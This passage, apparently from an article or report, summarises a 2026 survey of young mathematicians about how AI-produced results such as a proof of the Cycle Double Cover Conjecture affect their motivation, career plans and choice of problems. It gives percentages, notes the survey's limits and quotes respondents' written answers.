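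Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months". DeepTech reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that over half of those who used AI in their research did not enjoy it. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic post. Even so, 62% of those with an AI subscription paid for it at least partly themselves.

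Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey "an informal temperature check", and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Almost all responses came in before 6 October, so they don't reflect the largest release. They followed the July proof, but also the Jacobian counterexample, the August results and Navier–Stokes, and the questions don't distinguish between them. The introduction's list of events that made the survey necessary goes from May to August, as OpenAI did.

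Some of the written answers concern problems like the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. One respondent wrote that "it feels risky to work on publicly known conjectures", because an AI might solve one in a single attempt after a person had spent two months on it. This had already put the respondent off at least two projects. Another said that nobody could safely list open problems at the end of a paper any more. These respondents were staying away from such problems because they expected an AI to solve them easily, whereas Sutherland had suggested in July that a conjecture's reputation for difficulty keeps people away.

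Others were less troubled. One mainly wanted to know the answers and didn't much mind AI taking over the search for proofs, saying "however I get to know is fine." Another was relieved that new results might count for less and hoped this would end the pressure to publish.

When respondents mentioned particular AI results that had hurt colleagues, they named the non-sofic group and a later result in percolation theory, which had overtaken work in progress. The July proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture did less such harm, since no other researchers are known to have been close to a proof. One respondent wrote that AI "only really entered my radar around July of this year", but didn't name a result, and at least half a dozen AI results came out that month.
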